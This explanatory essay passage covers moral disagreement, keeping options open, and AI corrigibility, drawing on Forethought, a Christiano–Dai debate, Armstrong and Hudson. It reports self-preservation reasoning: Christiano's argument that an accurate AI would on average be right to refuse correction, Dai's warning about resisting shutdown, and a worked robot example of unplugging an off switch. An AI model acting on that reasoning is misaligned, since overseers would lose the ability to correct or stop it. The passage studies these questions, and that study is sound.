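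People today widely agree that health and wealth are valuable, but these are useful for almost any goal. They may disagree more once they are rich enough to pursue what they want for its own sake. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters would both cure diseases first, but later they would want to create very different lives. The people a trustee acts for may likewise agree while it gathers resources, then disagree about how to spend them.

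Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Most people have reflected very little so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence of where more reflection would take them.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, shows that people's views improve with time. People judge past views by modern standards, so modern views naturally look better to them. Some changes came from pressure rather than reflection. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the U.S. government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Other changes came because mistreated groups protested, which farm animals cannot do and future digital minds might never do if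 people designed them not to complain.

The argument also depends on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, reflection may lead people to the same beliefs, but the truth may seem so strange that they don't want to act on it. If they don't, people who start with different views have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who conclude that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of minds should have them.

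People may also not want to act on what they would conclude after reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner would probably not give the money to strangers instead just because they might prefer that after a million years of thought. Greater wealth may not change this much. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

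These are philosophical arguments, not measurements of what people do after long reflection. The walking comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers toward the same place, but good arguments might draw people toward the same view. Forethought thinks people should mostly act as if broad agreement is possible, partly because their actions can do more good if it is.

Its authors are more hopeful about trade. If even one person in a million reached the correct view, that minority might get much of what it valued by bargaining. For example, people who care little about digital minds might agree to treat them well in return for something they want more. But threats could undo these gains, since someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does.

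Trade also requires that people with different views still hold some power when the decision is made. If a few people control everything, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct view. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that a single dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out.

A trustee whose principals may never agree therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements as well as a date for the decision. Under majority rule, for example, the majority could forbid something a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it.

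### Whether the principals can still steer

Principals hold an option only if they can understand what their agent has gathered and redirect it.

In the forest example, felling now was worth 1.5 and waiting was worth 1.4 if a unit of resources could restore half a unit of forest. This assumed that residents who wanted the forest back could direct the resources to restoring it. Suppose instead that an AI system has invested the resources in thousands of companies and contracts that the residents don't understand, and they have only a probability r of being able to redirect the resources. Felling now is then worth 0.9 + 0.6r. The standing forest is easier to understand and keep, and if waiting is still worth 1.4, felling now is better only if r is above 83%.

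Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about whether a corrigible AI, one that stays under its user's control and accepts correction or being switched off, could gather resources as effectively as rivals that answer to nobody. Dai's best example of the difficulty was a person playing chess against a superhuman program. She may know that her opponent is gaining better positions, but her only remedy is to let a program of her own choose every move to win. She can no longer choose how the game is played, because insisting on any preference might make her lose.

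Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to choose the moves. If she expects rivals' resources to be more useful than her own, an AI that serves her will gather what the rivals are gathering. He argued that even keeping her "in control" of those resources has to mean control as she would judge it after reflection, because in a complicated situation she may be unable to tell whether she has it.

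Dai warned that this answer could lead an AI to resist being switched off if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that its user would want it to keep running if she thought about it carefully. Christiano agreed that following someone's considered preferences is different from being corrigible, and said people might want to guarantee, as a precaution, that they can always correct an AI. But he thought that an AI with accurate beliefs and a good understanding of people would be right on average if it decided not to accept correction. Dai answered that the AI would also have to learn the right way to reflect, and whose reflection to follow. Christiano accepted that an AI might fail to try to do the right thing, and called this the main way the approach could go wrong.

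The discussion also separated two kinds of understanding. A user might understand the reasons for a plan herself, or she might only take part in a procedure, perhaps with help from other AI systems, that rates the plan as good. Allowing plans she understands only in the second way might let an AI match a superhuman rival, but her control would be only as good as the procedure.

*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) argues that, outside a few simple cases, an AI cannot be corrigible in a strong sense unless someone works out what people value, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. If an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation, the user's right to object would mean little. Christiano agreed that nobody had yet precisely defined corrigibility.

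Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) partly answers Dai by changing how designers reward the agent. Suppose a robot would earn a reward of 10 for finishing a task, but its owner is about to stop it. The robot can unplug its off switch, which lowers its reward by 1. The designers also give it a way to refuse correction without losing any reward. They then immediately give it the reward it predicts it would get by refusing, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus, here 0.5, if it accepts correction.

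| What the robot does | Value under its original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task and refuses correction | 10 | 10 |
| Does the task and accepts correction | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplugs the switch and refuses correction | 9 | 9 |
| Unplugs the switch and accepts correction | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot refuses correction under its original goal, but under the new one it does the task and lets its owner stop it. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with the new goal does as well as one with the original goal until someone asks it to change. Agents also learned such goals in two gridworld experiments.

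This weakens Dai's claim that an agent has to choose between being correctable and being competitive, but doesn't remove the problem. Hudson notes that the method does not by itself make an agent keep people informed, so they may not know when to correct it. People can also lose control if the agent can disable the correction channel without giving anything up. And the agent accepts corrections from whoever controls the channel, so it is no safer than the people who correct it.

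### Safeguards and what they cost

A safeguard that makes the later decider more reliable can make waiting worthwhile. If the later government has an 80% chance of choosing well, preserving the marsh is worth 60, less than the 61 from draining it now, so the present government should drain it. If an independent panel would raise that chance to 90%, preserving is worth 63, so the present government should preserve the marsh and pay up to 2 for the panel.

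Many safeguards also limit what later people can do, including good things. Forethought proposes the first three in this table, and Hudson's method is one way to provide the fourth.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it costs in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban on settling space | A hasty division of resources that nobody can undo | Nobody can use those resources in the meantime, even for purposes that everyone supports |
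| Clauses that make treaties lapse unless governments renew them | Bad terms becoming permanent | Good terms can lapse too, so nobody can rely on them for long-term plans |
| Spreading power over AI among many countries and companies | One ruler or company making every decision | Changing course requires more people to agree, even when the need is urgent |
| Keeping AI systems correctable | A mistaken goal becoming permanent | Principals cannot bind the system against their own later mistakes, or against someone who takes over the channel for corrections |

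A safeguard against one irreversible loss can cause another. Forethought imagines that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce the value of the future by 5%. If survival without that government is worth 100, not creating it is worth 99 on average and creating it is worth 95. The government would be worth creating only if the risk were above 5%.
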